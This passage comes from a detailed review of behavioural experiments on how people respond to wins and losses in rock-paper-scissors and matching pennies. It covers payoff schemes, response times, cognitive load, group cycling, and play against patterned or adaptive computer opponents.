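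An opponent who knew these rates could gain about 0.15 points a round after the player loses, but only about 0.04 after the player wins. But these are group averages, and Sundvall and Dyson found that few individuals showed such biases against an unexploitable opponent.

### Changing the value of wins and losses

Forder and Dyson asked whether players shift so often after losses because a loss of one point feels worse than a gain of one point feels good. Earlier research on decisions under risk suggests that losses count about twice as much as equal gains. They therefore had each of their 36 participants play 150 rounds under each of three payoff schemes:

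| Scheme | Win | Draw | Loss | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Win-heavy | +2 | 0 | −1 | +0.33 |
| Lose-heavy | +1 | 0 | −2 | −0.33 |

The three moves earn the same average in every scheme, so a player who cares only about points has no reason to respond differently from one scheme to another. But participants stayed after 35.9% of wins in the baseline scheme and 48.4% in the win-heavy one. In the lose-heavy scheme they stayed after 43.0%, which did not differ reliably from the baseline. Shifting after losses hardly changed, and averaged 78.5% across the three schemes. The researchers had expected people to shift more when the penalty for a loss was doubled, but they did not.

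Participants also wore electrodes that recorded electrical activity at the scalp. One signal, *feedback-related negativity*, appears about a quarter of a second after a person learns a result. Another, *stimulus-preceding negativity*, builds up while the person waits for the result. Both varied with the payoff scheme after wins, but not after losses or draws.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from choices. Finding a reliable effect after wins but not after losses does not by itself show that the two effects differ. For feedback-related negativity, the direct test of whether the payoffs' influence depended on the result gave a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there is no real effect. The p-value for the anticipatory signal was much further above the cutoff.

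Dahal and colleagues did not find the same response to payoffs in a later experiment, in which another 36 people played under the win-heavy and lose-heavy schemes. The rate of staying after wins differed by 3.5 percentage points between the two schemes, and the rate of shifting after losses differed by 2.6 points, but neither difference was reliable. This is only a partial test of the earlier result, because the experiment had no baseline scheme, and the clearest difference in 2016 was between the baseline and win-heavy schemes.

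### Whether the results need two kinds of thinking

Forder and Dyson explain their results with the distinction, popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, controlled System 2. They attribute lose-shift mainly to System 1, because players chose quickly after losses and did not respond to the payoffs, and win-stay to System 2, because players chose more slowly after wins and did respond to them. The median time to choose a move averaged 708 milliseconds after a win, 555 after a loss and 505 after a draw.

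However, responding to payoffs is not good evidence of controlled thinking. In the simplest account of learning from reward, a larger reward makes an animal or person more likely to repeat an action, without deliberation. Careful thought would not have led players to stay more often in the win-heavy scheme, because staying earned no more than shifting.

The response times raise another problem for the idea that players shift automatically after a loss. If they did, staying would require them to override the impulse and should have taken longer. Forder and Dyson found no sign that the difference in speed between staying and shifting depended on the previous result. Players responded faster after losses whether they stayed or shifted.

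Draws don't fit the two-system account either. In the second experiment by Dahal and colleagues, 36 people gained a point for each draw in some blocks and lost a point for each draw in others. They shifted after 64.0% of draws that gained a point and 73.7% of draws that lost one, while their shifting after wins and losses hardly changed. When the running score was on the screen, they chose about as quickly after draws as after losses. Their responses after draws were therefore both fast and sensitive to payoffs, a combination the account does not predict.

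The number of points a draw was worth did not fully determine how people responded to it. Dahal and colleagues combined this experiment with their first and compared draws with wins and losses of the same value. Players shifted after 66.6% of draws worth one point and 62.0% of wins worth one point. When draws and losses both lost players a point, the shift rates were nearly identical, at 73.7% and 74.1%.

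### Speed after losing

People can play faster after losses than after wins either because they hurry after losing or because they pause after winning. Dyson (2024), in *Post-loss speeding or post-win slowing?*, tried to separate these explanations by varying the conditions and checking which response time changed. In one experiment, 72 students played rock-paper-scissors against a random opponent, with and without the words "win", "lose" or "draw" after each round. They always saw both players' moves, so they could work out the result without the words.

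| Previous result | With the word | Without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 671 ms | 515 ms |
| Loss | 525 ms | 530 ms |

The word slowed responses after a win by about 150 milliseconds and had almost no effect after a loss. In a dice game with preset results, Dyson also varied the share of rounds that players won. As that share rose from 25% to 75%, response times fell from 667 to 453 milliseconds after wins, but only from 500 to 422 after losses. Players may have paused to enjoy their wins, which would explain the slower responses without any careful planning of the next move.

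Gambling experiments suggest that people can also speed up after a loss. In *Winning and Losing*, people started the next round sooner after losing a gamble than after winning one or after a neutral round with no gamble. A pause after winning can't explain the difference between losses and neutral rounds. *A direct and conceptual replication of post-loss speeding when gambling* discusses frustration as a possible cause and cites an experiment in which hungry rats ran faster down a second runway after not finding the food they expected in the first.

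If people do hurry after losing, that may not be why they shift. In the second experiment by Dahal and colleagues, players responded faster after losses and draws than after wins only when the screen showed a running score, but they shifted equally often whether or not the score was shown. In some blocks of Dyson's 2021 experiment, players had to press an extra key before choosing a move, which added about 400 milliseconds to each round. This did not weaken the habit, as players shifted after 75.4% of losses, compared with 76.6% when they could choose at once, but the delay may have been too short to matter.

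### Playing while counting backwards

Giving people a second mental task as they play provides stronger evidence that they normally hold back an impulse to shift. In *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load*, students played 180 rounds of a form of matching pennies on a tablet. Eight counted backwards aloud from 999 in threes as they played, and another eight only played.

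Players who weren't counting stayed after wins and shifted after losses close to 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Counting raised lose-shift by 30% to 40% but left win-stay unchanged. The pattern was the same in a version where players guided a cartoon raccoon to one of two trees.

They also tested whether the impulse fades by having twelve more people count while playing, with a blank screen of 1, 6.5 or 12 seconds between rounds. People shifted less often after losses as the delay grew, but the delay did not affect how often they stayed after wins. The memory of a loss may therefore influence the next choice for only a few seconds. This could also explain why an extra keypress lasting less than half a second made no difference in rock-paper-scissors.

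Children aged five to nine, who had no second task, also shifted after losses more often than adults who weren't counting. The researchers argue that shifting after a loss is a reflex that the front of the brain normally suppresses. This region is occupied when adults count and is still developing in young children. The children and the counting adults both took longer over each round than adults who weren't counting, so a high rate of lose-shift does not depend on responding quickly.

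The researchers also consider it possible that counting leaves less room in memory. A player who can't keep several rounds in mind might rely more on the last one, without losing control of a reflex. This doesn't by itself explain why win-stay didn't also increase, since a player who relies more on the last round could respond to a win as well as a loss.

The findings come from small groups after many exclusions. In the adult part of the raccoon experiment, the researchers analyzed 25 of the original 56 people, and they removed nine for following a strong pattern such as strict alternation. The opponent chose at random only when it found no regularities in the player's past choices and results. When it found one, it used it to make the player lose. People who weren't counting therefore had a reason to suppress their habits, unlike players in the rock-paper-scissors experiments.

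### Runs of staying and shifting

The measures so far cover one choice at a time, but a win or loss might affect more than the next choice. Earlier research had found that people switch choices less after a task in which they made gains and more after one in which they made losses. Dyson and Asad (2021), in *A micro-genesis account of longer-form reinforcement learning in structured and unstructured environments*, looked for the beginnings of these tendencies within a single game. These would make two stays in a row most common after a win and two shifts in a row most common after a loss. They expected neither pattern against a random opponent, because players can't win more often by playing differently.

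They reanalyzed four experiments against random opponents, including three of those described above, and kept 145 of the 148 players. They found neither pattern, and the differences were in the opposite direction. Repeated staying was less common after wins (26.6%) than after losses (33.1%), and repeated shifting was more common after wins (38.3%) than after losses (34.3%).

These results are consistent with the higher rate of staying immediately after a win. The 33.1% appears to be the chance of a second stay once the first has happened, because players stay after only about 23% of losses, and the share of losses followed by two stays can't be higher than that. Staying after a loss is unusual for these players, so when they do it they may be repeating a move regardless of results, which would make a second stay more likely.

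Dyson and Asad also examined six experiments in which people faced a random opponent in some blocks and a different computer in others. For some participants, the other computer played one move two thirds of the time, so they could win more often by repeating the move that beat it. For the rest, the other computer responded to the participant's recent moves. Against the random opponent, the rate of repeated staying was 40.3% in the first group and 31.1% in the second.

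The researchers interpret this as calmness after winning, which carries over from one opponent to another. But the figure was higher after losses and draws as well as wins, so the first group may simply have learned to repeat moves. The order of the blocks also varied, so some participants played random blocks before they had met the other computer. The comparison shows that play against a random opponent depends on the other opponents in the experiment, but it does not show exactly what people carry over.

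### What players believe about the opponent

People may also play differently if they think they face a person. In *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2026) had 46 people play about 140 rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a brain scanner. They introduced each participant to an experimenter who was supposedly the opponent, but a program had fixed the results in advance, with equal numbers of wins, losses and draws.

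These participants repeated their move after 25.8% of wins, 29.3% of losses and 26.4% of draws. They changed moves more often than they would by chance after all three results, and their outcome dependence was slightly negative, at −3.5 percentage points. Zheltyakova and colleagues suggest that players avoided repeating a winning move because they expected a human opponent to notice and counter it.

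The experiment had no group that knew it was playing a computer, so it can't show that the belief caused the difference. It also differed from the earlier experiments in other ways, such as having participants play only four rounds at a time, with rests and often another task in between. Dyson and colleagues had tried to change how human the computer seemed by giving participants a short mental exercise before the game, but this apparently did not work.

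Experimenters also can't use a random opponent to learn whether people would give up a habit that lost them points. Suppose two players both shift after 77% of losses, but one would stop as soon as an opponent began to exploit the pattern and the other would continue. Against a random computer, they have the same record and the same expected score. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs an opponent against whom a player's choices affect the expected score.

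## Competitive games between people

A habit that doesn't lower a player's score against a random computer can lower it against a person who notices the habit. The other person also has habits, so a player may have good reason to respond to recent rounds. Researchers have mainly studied such games in two ways, either giving players a new opponent from a small group in each round or keeping the same two people together throughout.

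### Groups of six with changing opponents

In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou divided 360 students at Zhejiang University in China into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds, and a computer paired its members at random in each round. After each round, players saw both moves and their own payoff, but not their next opponent's past moves. A loss earned nothing, a draw one point and a win between 1.1 and 100 points, depending on the group. Students expected to earn about 50 yuan.

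In one group where a win was worth 1.1 points, all six players settled on rock after 72 rounds and never switched. Each then earned 1 point a round from draws, compared with an average of 0.7 for random play. Any of them could have earned an extra 0.1 points by switching to paper. The researchers left this group out of their analysis.

Players in the other 59 groups chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, close to equilibrium. But their choices depended on the previous result. Zhou reports that when a win was worth 2 points, players repeated a move most often after a win, less often after a draw and least often after a loss. After a win, staying was considerably more common than either kind of shift. When a win was worth at least 2 points, players who had just lost were more likely to downgrade, for example from rock to scissors, than to upgrade or stay.

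Some news coverage reversed the direction in which losers shifted. The San Francisco Bay Area radio station KALW (2014) reported that losers tended to follow the order of the game's name, moving from rock to paper and from paper to scissors. The groups drifted in that order, but individual losers tended to go the other way.

### How individual responses make a group cycle

To measure the drift, Wang, Xu and Zhou counted how many of the six players in each group chose each move in every round. They plotted these counts as a point in a triangle, with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors at the center, and added up the point's turns around the center. The point moved erratically, but in 48 of the 59 groups it turned further in the direction from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again, than in the reverse direction. A full cycle took about 32 to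 56 rounds on average, depending on the payoff for a win. The point cycled slightly faster in the second half of the game.

Suppose that four players choose rock, one chooses paper and one chooses scissors. Winners and players who draw then stay, while losers upgrade or downgrade with equal probability. The scissors player probably meets rock, loses and changes moves. The paper player also probably meets rock, but wins and stays. Averaging over all possible pairings gives these numbers:

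| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| This round | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Next round, on average | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The group moves towards paper even though losers have no preference for upgrading. Once paper is common, the same process favors scissors, and then rock. If all six players instead shifted 60% of the time regardless of the result, paper and scissors would each average 1.9 players in the next round, so the group would not cycle in either direction.

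Wang, Xu and Zhou tested this explanation by measuring how often players stayed, upgraded and downgraded after each result, and calculating how fast a group with those habits would cycle. They then repeated the calculation, keeping the rates of staying the same but making upgrades and downgrades equally common.

| Points for a win | Observed cycles per 100 rounds | Calculated from responses to results | Calculated with equal upgrades and downgrades |
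|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The first calculation comes close to the observed speeds without any adjustable numbers. The second shows that differences in how often players repeated a move account for more than half of the cycling. A model in which players considered only their own last move, not its result, predicted almost no cycling.

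*Incentive and stability in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang and Xu, 2014) calculates that a group also cycles in this direction if everyone plays the move that would have beaten their last opponent. The direction of the cycle therefore doesn't show whether players were responding to wins and losses out of habit or trying to predict their next opponent.

### Changing the payoff for a win

Wang and Xu added two more versions of the game, for a total of 504 students in 84 groups. In one, a win was worth the same as a draw. In the other, a draw was worth nothing, like a loss. The table shows what players did after all results combined:

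| Points for a win | Stay | Upgrade | Downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as a draw) | 70.8% | 16.4% | 12.8% |
| 1.1 | 53.1% | 24.7% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| 4 | 41.1% | 28.8% | 30.1% |
| 9 | 37.0% | 29.7% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 38.6% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| 1, with draws worth nothing | 37.6% | 29.0% | 33.4% |

Players in all seven versions stayed more often than chance predicts, whereas people facing a random computer stayed in only about 29% of rounds.

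Players stayed less often after every result when a win paid more relative to a draw. The rank correlation between this relative payoff and staying was −0.53 after draws, −0.29 after wins and −0.12 after losses, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. The decline after wins seems to conflict with Forder and Dyson's experiment, in which people stayed more often after winning when a win paid more.

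However, the change in payoffs affected the value of draws more than the value of wins. To keep expected earnings equal, the researchers paid less cash per point when a win earned more points. A win was worth about 0.24 yuan in the 1.1-point game and 0.45 yuan in the 100-point game. The value of a draw fell from 0.21 yuan, almost as much as a win, to less than 0.005 yuan. This may explain why how often players stayed changed the most after draws.

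Larger payoffs also changed the direction of shifts after losses, with players downgrading more often and upgrading less often. Wang and Xu found that win-stay, lose-shift became less common overall, while playing the move that would have beaten the last opponent became slightly more common. The second trend was weak, with a correlation of 0.10. Players also faced a different opponent in the next round four times out of five, so the last opponent's move was only a rough guide to the next one's.

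The game is zero-sum in the usual sense only when a win is worth 2 points, because the two players' points then always total 2. With larger payoffs, players as a group earn more if they avoid draws. Wang, Xu and Zhou calculated that a group with ideal response habits could earn about 10% more than random players when a win is worth many points. Players in their experiment earned slightly more than random players would, which Wang, Xu and Zhou interpret as a sign that players were adjusting this way. But in all three games with a payoff above 2, the gain was smaller than its standard error, so it could easily have been chance.

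### Playing the same person throughout

Zhou predicted that the result of a round would affect a player's next move less in fixed pairs than in groups of six. In a group of six, a player has only a one in five chance of meeting the same opponent twice in a row, and so has little reason to hide a habit. In a fixed pair, each player sees every move the other makes. Zhou expected both players to choose each move close to a third of the time after every result, and perhaps to show no preference for repeating a winning move.

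Zhang and colleagues had online workers play 100 rounds with one anonymous partner. The players learned the payoffs by playing and received a small bonus for points. Of the 90 people in the analysis, 36 responded differently depending on the result. If nobody had responded to results, a test at the usual 5% level would have flagged only four or five people. Some of the 36 followed win-stay, lose-shift, while others shifted after wins and stayed after losses. In an earlier account of the experiment, Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez wrote that "many" players followed this reverse pattern.

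Of the other 54 players, some stayed often whatever the result, some rarely stayed, and many had no clear preference. Some may have responded to results too weakly for the test to detect. Suppose a player stays after 45% of wins, 35% of draws and 25% of losses, and otherwise upgrades and downgrades equally often. The test would detect this player only about one time in four with 100 rounds, and two times in three with 300.

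The researchers also excluded three pairs because at least one member repeated the same choice in more than half of the rounds. They meant to remove inattentive players, but may have removed some with a strong tendency to stay. The same criterion would have excluded many people in the Chinese groups, where players stayed in 44% of rounds when a win was worth 2 points.

In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul (2020) analyzed 58 pairs of college students who played 300 rounds for course credit, gaining three points for a win and losing one for a loss. On average, the winner of each pair finished with 19.3 more wins than the loser. Two players choosing at random would differ by 11.3 wins on average, because one usually gets ahead by luck. Some players were therefore exploiting their opponents, but the average advantage beyond luck was only about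 eight wins.

Players rarely won in streaks. Streaks might have occurred if players had spotted a temporary pattern and used it until the opponent changed. Brockbank and Vul suggest that players instead exploited stable tendencies, such as an opponent's preference for rock. A perfect opponent who knew how often each player chose each of the three moves could have gained more than the winners did.

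They also calculated how much this perfect opponent could gain from other habits. Knowing how a player shifted after wins, losses and draws was more useful than knowing only the player's last move or only the opponent's last move. This suggests people respond to results even in fixed pairs, though not necessarily by following win-stay, lose-shift.

The gains in these calculations are probably too high, because they use the same 300 rounds to identify a habit and to estimate its value. Even random choices contain accidental patterns. A random player would appear to give away about 25 net wins through a habit that depends on three possible preceding events, such as a win, loss or draw, and about 44 through one that depends on nine. The comparison above is fair because each of its habits depends on three. But Brockbank and Vul found the largest gain for a habit that depends on nine, which combine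 the last result with the player's last stay or shift, so chance may account for part of its lead.

### Why the experiments differ

Changing opponents may explain why players in the Chinese groups stayed so often, but comparing these experiments can't establish this, because the players in the three experiments also differed in nationality, pay and setting. A better test would vary only whether the opponent changes. Arai and colleagues cite an experiment in which staying after a win depended on whether the player still faced the same opponent, but shifting after a loss did not.

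Payoffs are a less likely explanation for differences between the Chinese groups and Brockbank and Vul's pairs. Adding one point to every result in Brockbank and Vul's experiment gives 4 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, the same as in one of the Chinese games. In Zhang and colleagues' game, rock beating scissors earned more than the other wins. Their players may have responded differently to different wins, and counting all wins together would hide any such difference.

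Wang, Xu and Zhou averaged more than 100,000 choices, enough to reveal a weak tendency in the population. Zhang and colleagues tested each person's 100 choices separately, which could reveal only strong habits. A population can therefore show a clear average response even when most people in it show no detectable response individually.

### When the average describes nobody

An average can also combine opposite habits. Imagine ten people who stay at these rates:

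| Players | Stay after a win | Stay after a loss | Outcome dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who lean towards win-stay, lose-shift | 65% | 15% | +50 points |
| Four who ignore results | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Two who do the reverse | 15% | 65% | −50 points |
| Average of all ten | 43% | 33% | +10 points |

The average suggests a mild tendency towards win-stay, lose-shift, but none of the ten people has a mild tendency. Four have a much stronger one, and the other six either don't respond to wins and losses or respond in the opposite direction. Eliaz and Rubinstein's guessers and misleaders, who leaned in opposite directions, are a real example.

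The difference affects how much an opponent can gain by predicting them. An opponent who always expects these people to repeat a winning move, and plays to beat it, gains 0.145 points a round on average. An opponent who knows each person's habits gains 0.255, mainly by playing differently against the two people who do the reverse. Both figures assume that when these people shift, they upgrade and downgrade equally often.

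### Individual habits and personality

Arai and colleagues studied whether such differences reflect lasting traits. Their volunteers played 300 rounds online against an adaptive program that predicted each choice from both sides' last two moves. They recruited 1,370 people but kept only 298 who completed the game and seemed engaged. These players lost to the program by an average of 15.4 rounds.

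For each player, the researchers checked 54 simple rules, such as "upgrade after a win", for periods in which the player followed the rule almost every time. They counted a rule as part of the player's repertoire if these periods lasted longer than in nearly all shuffled versions of the same game. Repertoires often included staying after a win but seldom staying after a loss, although one cluster of players did use that rule.

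Of the players, 193 also completed a 28-item questionnaire about traits associated with autism, which vary across the general population. The researchers derived 1,521 measures from each game and used them to predict the questionnaire scores of people whose data they had set aside. They judged the predictions by R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than giving everyone the average score. Average R² was above zero for social skills, imagination, preference for routine and the total score, and higher than when the researchers shuffled the players' identities. But the values were small, and the game measures did not appear to be related to task switching or interest in numbers and patterns.

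It is also unclear how stable these measures are. Fifteen people played twice, about ten minutes apart on average, and the correlations between their two games were not large. The experiment does not show that people with particular traits are more likely to follow win-stay, lose-shift. Most of the measures described how much a player's habits varied during the game and which habits appeared together, rather than how often the player stayed after winning or shifted after losing.

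The researchers used a program partly to give every participant the same opponent. But the program learned from each person's choices, so participants soon faced different moves. Some of the differences between participants may therefore have come from the program's responses to their early choices.

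## Experiments against computer opponents that follow a pattern

When a program follows a rule set in advance, the experimenter knows the best reply in every round, unlike in games between people. Under some rules, people lose points by staying after a win or shifting after a loss, so the experimenter can see whether they give up these habits. The rule may depend only on the last round or two, or it may apply a fixed level of level-k reasoning, as in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026).

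### Seven patterns of increasing complexity

In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) had more than 400 students play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, each against one of 15 programs. Seven programs followed a fixed pattern, and the other eight looked for patterns in the student's moves. Students knew they would face the same opponent throughout, but not whether it was a person or a computer.

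The seven patterned programs followed their rule in 90% of rounds and made each of the other two moves in 5%. A student who knew the rule could win 90% of rounds. The table lists six of the rules and the best replies to them. The win rates come from Brockbank (2023), *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions*, which covers the 217 students who faced these programs.

| What the program usually did | Best reply after a win | After a loss | After a draw | Students' win rate |
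|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded from its own last move | upgrade | stay | downgrade | 59–67% |
| Downgraded from its own last move | downgrade | upgrade | stay | 59–67% |
| Played what beats the student's last move | downgrade | downgrade | downgrade | 59–67% |
| Copied the student's last move | upgrade | upgrade | upgrade | 59–67% |
| Stayed after winning, upgraded after losing, downgraded after a draw | upgrade | downgrade | stay | 41.3% |
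| Upgraded after winning, downgraded after losing, stayed after a draw | downgrade | stay | upgrade | 39.7% |

The seventh program based each move on both its last result and its last stay or shift, so students had nine combinations to learn. They won 34.1% of rounds against it, no better than chance.

None of the six rules in the table rewards staying after a win. A student who always repeated a winning move, but otherwise made the best reply, would win at most 49% of rounds, because a repeated winning move succeeds only 5% of the time. Students won at least 59% of rounds on average against each of the four simplest programs, so many of them must have stopped repeating winning moves early and exploited the pattern for most of the game.

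Brockbank left out programs that a student could beat by repeating one move, since winning that way wouldn't prove that the student had noticed anything. This removed the simple patterns that reward win-stay, so the experiment can't show whether people learn faster when staying is rewarded.

Against the two programs that responded to results, students did better than chance only in the last 100 rounds, and even then they won reliably only after draws. One of these programs followed a version of win-stay, lose-shift, so students were poor at exploiting a habit that researchers often attribute to people.

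The students' own habits could explain some of their success against that program. A student who stayed after wins and draws, and shifted in a random direction after losses, would win 47.5% of rounds against it, with nine in ten of those wins following draws. But the same student would win only 5% of rounds against the other program, and real students won 39.7%, so win-stay, lose-shift can't account for both results.

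### Programs that learn the player's habits

The other eight programs in Brockbank and Vul (2021), *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, adapted to the student's play. Each program counted how often the student had made each choice in a given situation, predicted the most frequent one and played the move that beat it. The programs differed only in what they counted. The results below cover 192 students.

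| What the program used to predict the student | Counts kept | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| How often the student stayed, upgraded or downgraded | 3 | student |
| The same, measured from the program's last move | 3 | student |
| The student's last move | 9 | neither |
| The program's last move | 9 | student |
| The last result | 9 | neither |
| Both players' last moves | 27 | program |
| The student's last two moves | 27 | program |
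| The last result and the student's last stay or shift | 27 | program |

The program that used the last result would have exploited any steady tendency to stay after wins or shift after losses, but it only broke even against the 22 students who played it. Either the students had no strong habit of this kind, or they changed it too often for the program to exploit it.

However, the program that used both players' last moves did win. Those two moves also determine the result, but the program kept separate counts for each move. It could exploit a student who stayed after winning with rock but shifted after winning with scissors, whereas a program that counted all wins together would find no clear tendency. Students' responses to wins and losses may therefore have depended on the move they had just played.

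The two most successful programs beat most of the students they played. Only 4 of 20 students tied or beat the program that used their last two moves, and only 4 of 26 tied or beat the one that combined the last result with whether they had last stayed or shifted.

Students who beat the simplest programs must have exploited the programs' regularities, because unpredictable play would only have led to a draw on average. Brockbank found that students relied more on one kind of change from their own last move, such as repeated upgrading, if their program tracked their replies to its last move, and less if it tracked those changes.

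Making the same kind of change every round was risky in simulations. Brockbank had 1,000 simulated players do this against the program that tracked replies to its last move. About 36% gained 0.2 net wins a round, most of the others broke even, and roughly 10% lost every round. The students did much better on average, so they probably dropped the approach when it failed.

Brockbank and Vul also compared these results with their earlier experiment on pairs of students. Programs won more when they exploited habits from which an ideal opponent could have gained more in that experiment, with a correlation of 0.96 across the eight programs. This may overstate the similarity, because chance patterns inflate the estimated gains from the student pairs, especially for complex habits, which the programs also exploited best.

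### Two programs that respond to wins and losses

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues told 196 online workers that they would play 100 rounds against a computer algorithm. They used two programs. One usually stayed after winning and upgraded after losing. The other usually downgraded after winning and stayed after losing, which made win-stay a good rule for the person playing against it. Both programs followed their rule 80% of the time after wins and losses, and chose at random after draws.

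| Program's rule | Best reply after a win | Best reply after a loss | People's average lead in wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay after winning, upgrade after losing | upgrade | downgrade | 4.7 |
| Downgrade after winning, stay after losing | stay | upgrade | 19.1 |

A perfect player would finish about 61 wins ahead of either program. People did far worse, though better than chance. They did best when the correct move after a win was to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people notice when a computer repeats a move more easily than they notice which way it shifts.

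But people could have produced the same ranking without learning anything. Someone who always stayed after wins and shifted in a random direction after losses would finish about 8 wins ahead of the first program and 47 ahead of the second. The observed leads were smaller than these but larger than zero, the lead expected from random play, so a weak habit of win-stay, lose-shift could explain both. A third group playing against a random program would have shown how often these people stayed after wins when staying made no difference.

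People facing the second program stayed after most of their wins, and upgraded or downgraded less often. Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about what players did after losing to the first program. They report in their results section that players stayed more often than they made either kind of shift, but write in their discussion that players tended to change moves. Staying would have led to another loss four times out of five, so changing fits better with the players' small lead.

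The sample may also have been unusually attentive to the opponent. Zhang and colleagues excluded 129 of the 343 people who signed up because they failed a check in which they had to copy the opponent's previous move.

### When the best reply to a loss is to stay

Sundvall and Dyson tested more directly whether people find it hard to go against win-stay, lose-shift. In each of two experiments, 40 people played four blocks of 90 rounds, alternating between a random opponent and a patterned one. The patterned opponent usually downgraded from its own last move in the first experiment and usually upgraded in the second. These are the first two patterns in the table of Brockbank's programs, in reverse order.

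The best reply to a loss was therefore to upgrade in the first experiment and to stay in the second. If people shift automatically after losing, they should find the second rule harder. Even before learning the rules, players should also have made the best reply more often in the first experiment, because people facing a random computer in Forder and Dyson's experiment upgraded after losses far more often than they stayed.

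People won 49% of rounds against the patterned opponent in the first experiment and 47% in the second. Perfect play would have won about 80%. Across both experiments, people made the best reply after 60.3% of wins, 50.2% of draws and 42.8% of losses, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. They did this most often after wins, even though the best reply to a win was always to shift in a particular direction.

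Participants did not find it harder to stay after losses than to upgrade. Staying was reliably the most common response to a loss in the second experiment, but upgrading was not in the first. Sundvall and Dyson compared two statistical models of the best replies, and the data favored, by a factor of about 800, the model with no difference between the experiments. A conventional test was less clear (p = 0.061), but neither analysis supports the idea that staying after a loss is especially hard.

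Sundvall and Dyson suggest that losing itself interferes with learning. People replied less well after losses than after draws, though they had about as many of each to learn from. Part of the gap between wins and the other results arises simply because people win more once they know the pattern, so a larger share of their losses and draws comes from before they have learned it.

Only 17 people in the first experiment and 18 in the second learned the patterns well enough to win clearly more often than chance in both patterned blocks. The other participants' choices were close to random on average, so they were not defaulting to win-stay, lose-shift.

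Another unexpected result was that, in the blocks against a random opponent, people on average showed no reliable preference for staying or for either kind of shift after any outcome. Sundvall and Dyson also tested each person for a bias towards one of the three choices. The table combines both experiments, with two blocks for each of the 80 people.

| After a | Favored staying | Favored upgrading or downgrading | No detectable bias |
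|---|---|---|---|
| win | 29 | 54 | 77 |
| loss | 34 | 35 | 91 |
| draw | 35 | 21 | 104 |

About three blocks in each cell of the first column and six in each cell of the second would be expected by chance alone, so some people had real biases. But a bias towards staying after a win was less common than a bias towards shifting, and both were less common than no detectable bias.

However, the test could easily miss an ordinary lose-shift habit. To count as biased, a person with about 30 losses in a block had to make the same choice after at least 16 of them. Someone who shifted after 78% of losses, but upgraded and downgraded equally often, would usually count as unbiased. The table is therefore better evidence against a strong preference for one move than against lose-shift in general.

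The lack of a bias in the group averages is harder to dismiss, because earlier experiments with similar numbers of people had found one. Sundvall and Dyson suggest that playing against exploitable opponents in other blocks may have made people less predictable. They did not include a group that played only random opponents, which would have tested this.

### Winning and losing on purpose

A person who is trying to lose should treat a loss as a success. Zhang, Huynh and Dyson (2023) used this idea in *Deliberately making miskates* to separate responses to the words "win" and "lose" from responses to reaching a goal. In their third experiment, 84 students played matching pennies as the mismatcher, trying to win in some blocks and to lose in others.

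The computer played at random for a third of each patterned block. For the rest, it played runs of ten rounds, either choosing the same side of the coin every time or alternating between heads and tails. A player trying to win should stay after a win and shift after a loss when the computer repeats, and do the opposite when it alternates. These rules reverse when the goal is to lose.

| Goal | Computer | Best rule | Win rate | Stayed after wins | Shifted after losses |
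|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | repeats | win-stay, lose-shift | 65.5% | 78.7% | 55.7% |
| Win | alternates | win-shift, lose-stay | 60.3% | 34.2% | 43.1% |
| Lose | repeats | win-shift, lose-stay | 39.4% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Lose | alternates | win-stay, lose-shift | 42.0% | 61.5% | 57.6% |

Students changed their behavior to suit both the opponent and the goal. When trying to win, they stayed after 79% of wins against a repeating computer but 34% of wins against an alternating one. When trying to lose to a repeating computer, they stayed after 76% of losses. The first two experiments, which gave the two goals to different groups, produced similar rates.

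Zhang, Huynh and Dyson conclude that win-stay, lose-shift has no special status. Their main evidence is that students who followed the best rule more closely did better, and that this relation was at least as strong when the best rule was the opposite of win-stay, lose-shift. But that relation doesn't measure how often students followed each rule. When trying to win, they stayed after 79% of wins when staying was correct, but shifted after only 66% when shifting was correct. When trying to lose, they repeated a losing move 76% of the time when repeating was correct, but changed it only 58% of the time when changing was correct.

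Students may therefore have had some preference for repeating whatever had just achieved their goal. It is equally plausible that they found repetition easier to notice than alternation, since staying after a success was correct only against a computer that repeated its moves. They showed no similar preference for shifting after a failure. When trying to win, they shifted after 56% of the losses where shifting was correct and stayed after 57% of those where staying was correct.

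Students followed the best rule less consistently after failures than after successes, whichever goal they had. Zhang, Huynh and Dyson attribute this to the mismatch between the result and the goal. The experiment's design may also contribute. If a student followed the best rule perfectly against a repeating computer, more than four in five of their losses would come during the random stretches, where no rule works and a sensible player might try something else.

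### Reflexes or first guesses

If win-stay and lose-shift are reflexes, people have to suppress them to play well. *Cannabis use is associated with sexually dimorphic changes in executive control* applies this view to matching pennies against a computer that predicts the player's choices, where the researchers expect players to learn to suppress both responses. Forder and Dyson apply the view mainly to lose-shift. Alternatively, staying after a win and shifting after a loss may be first guesses about what will work, which people replace when they find something better.

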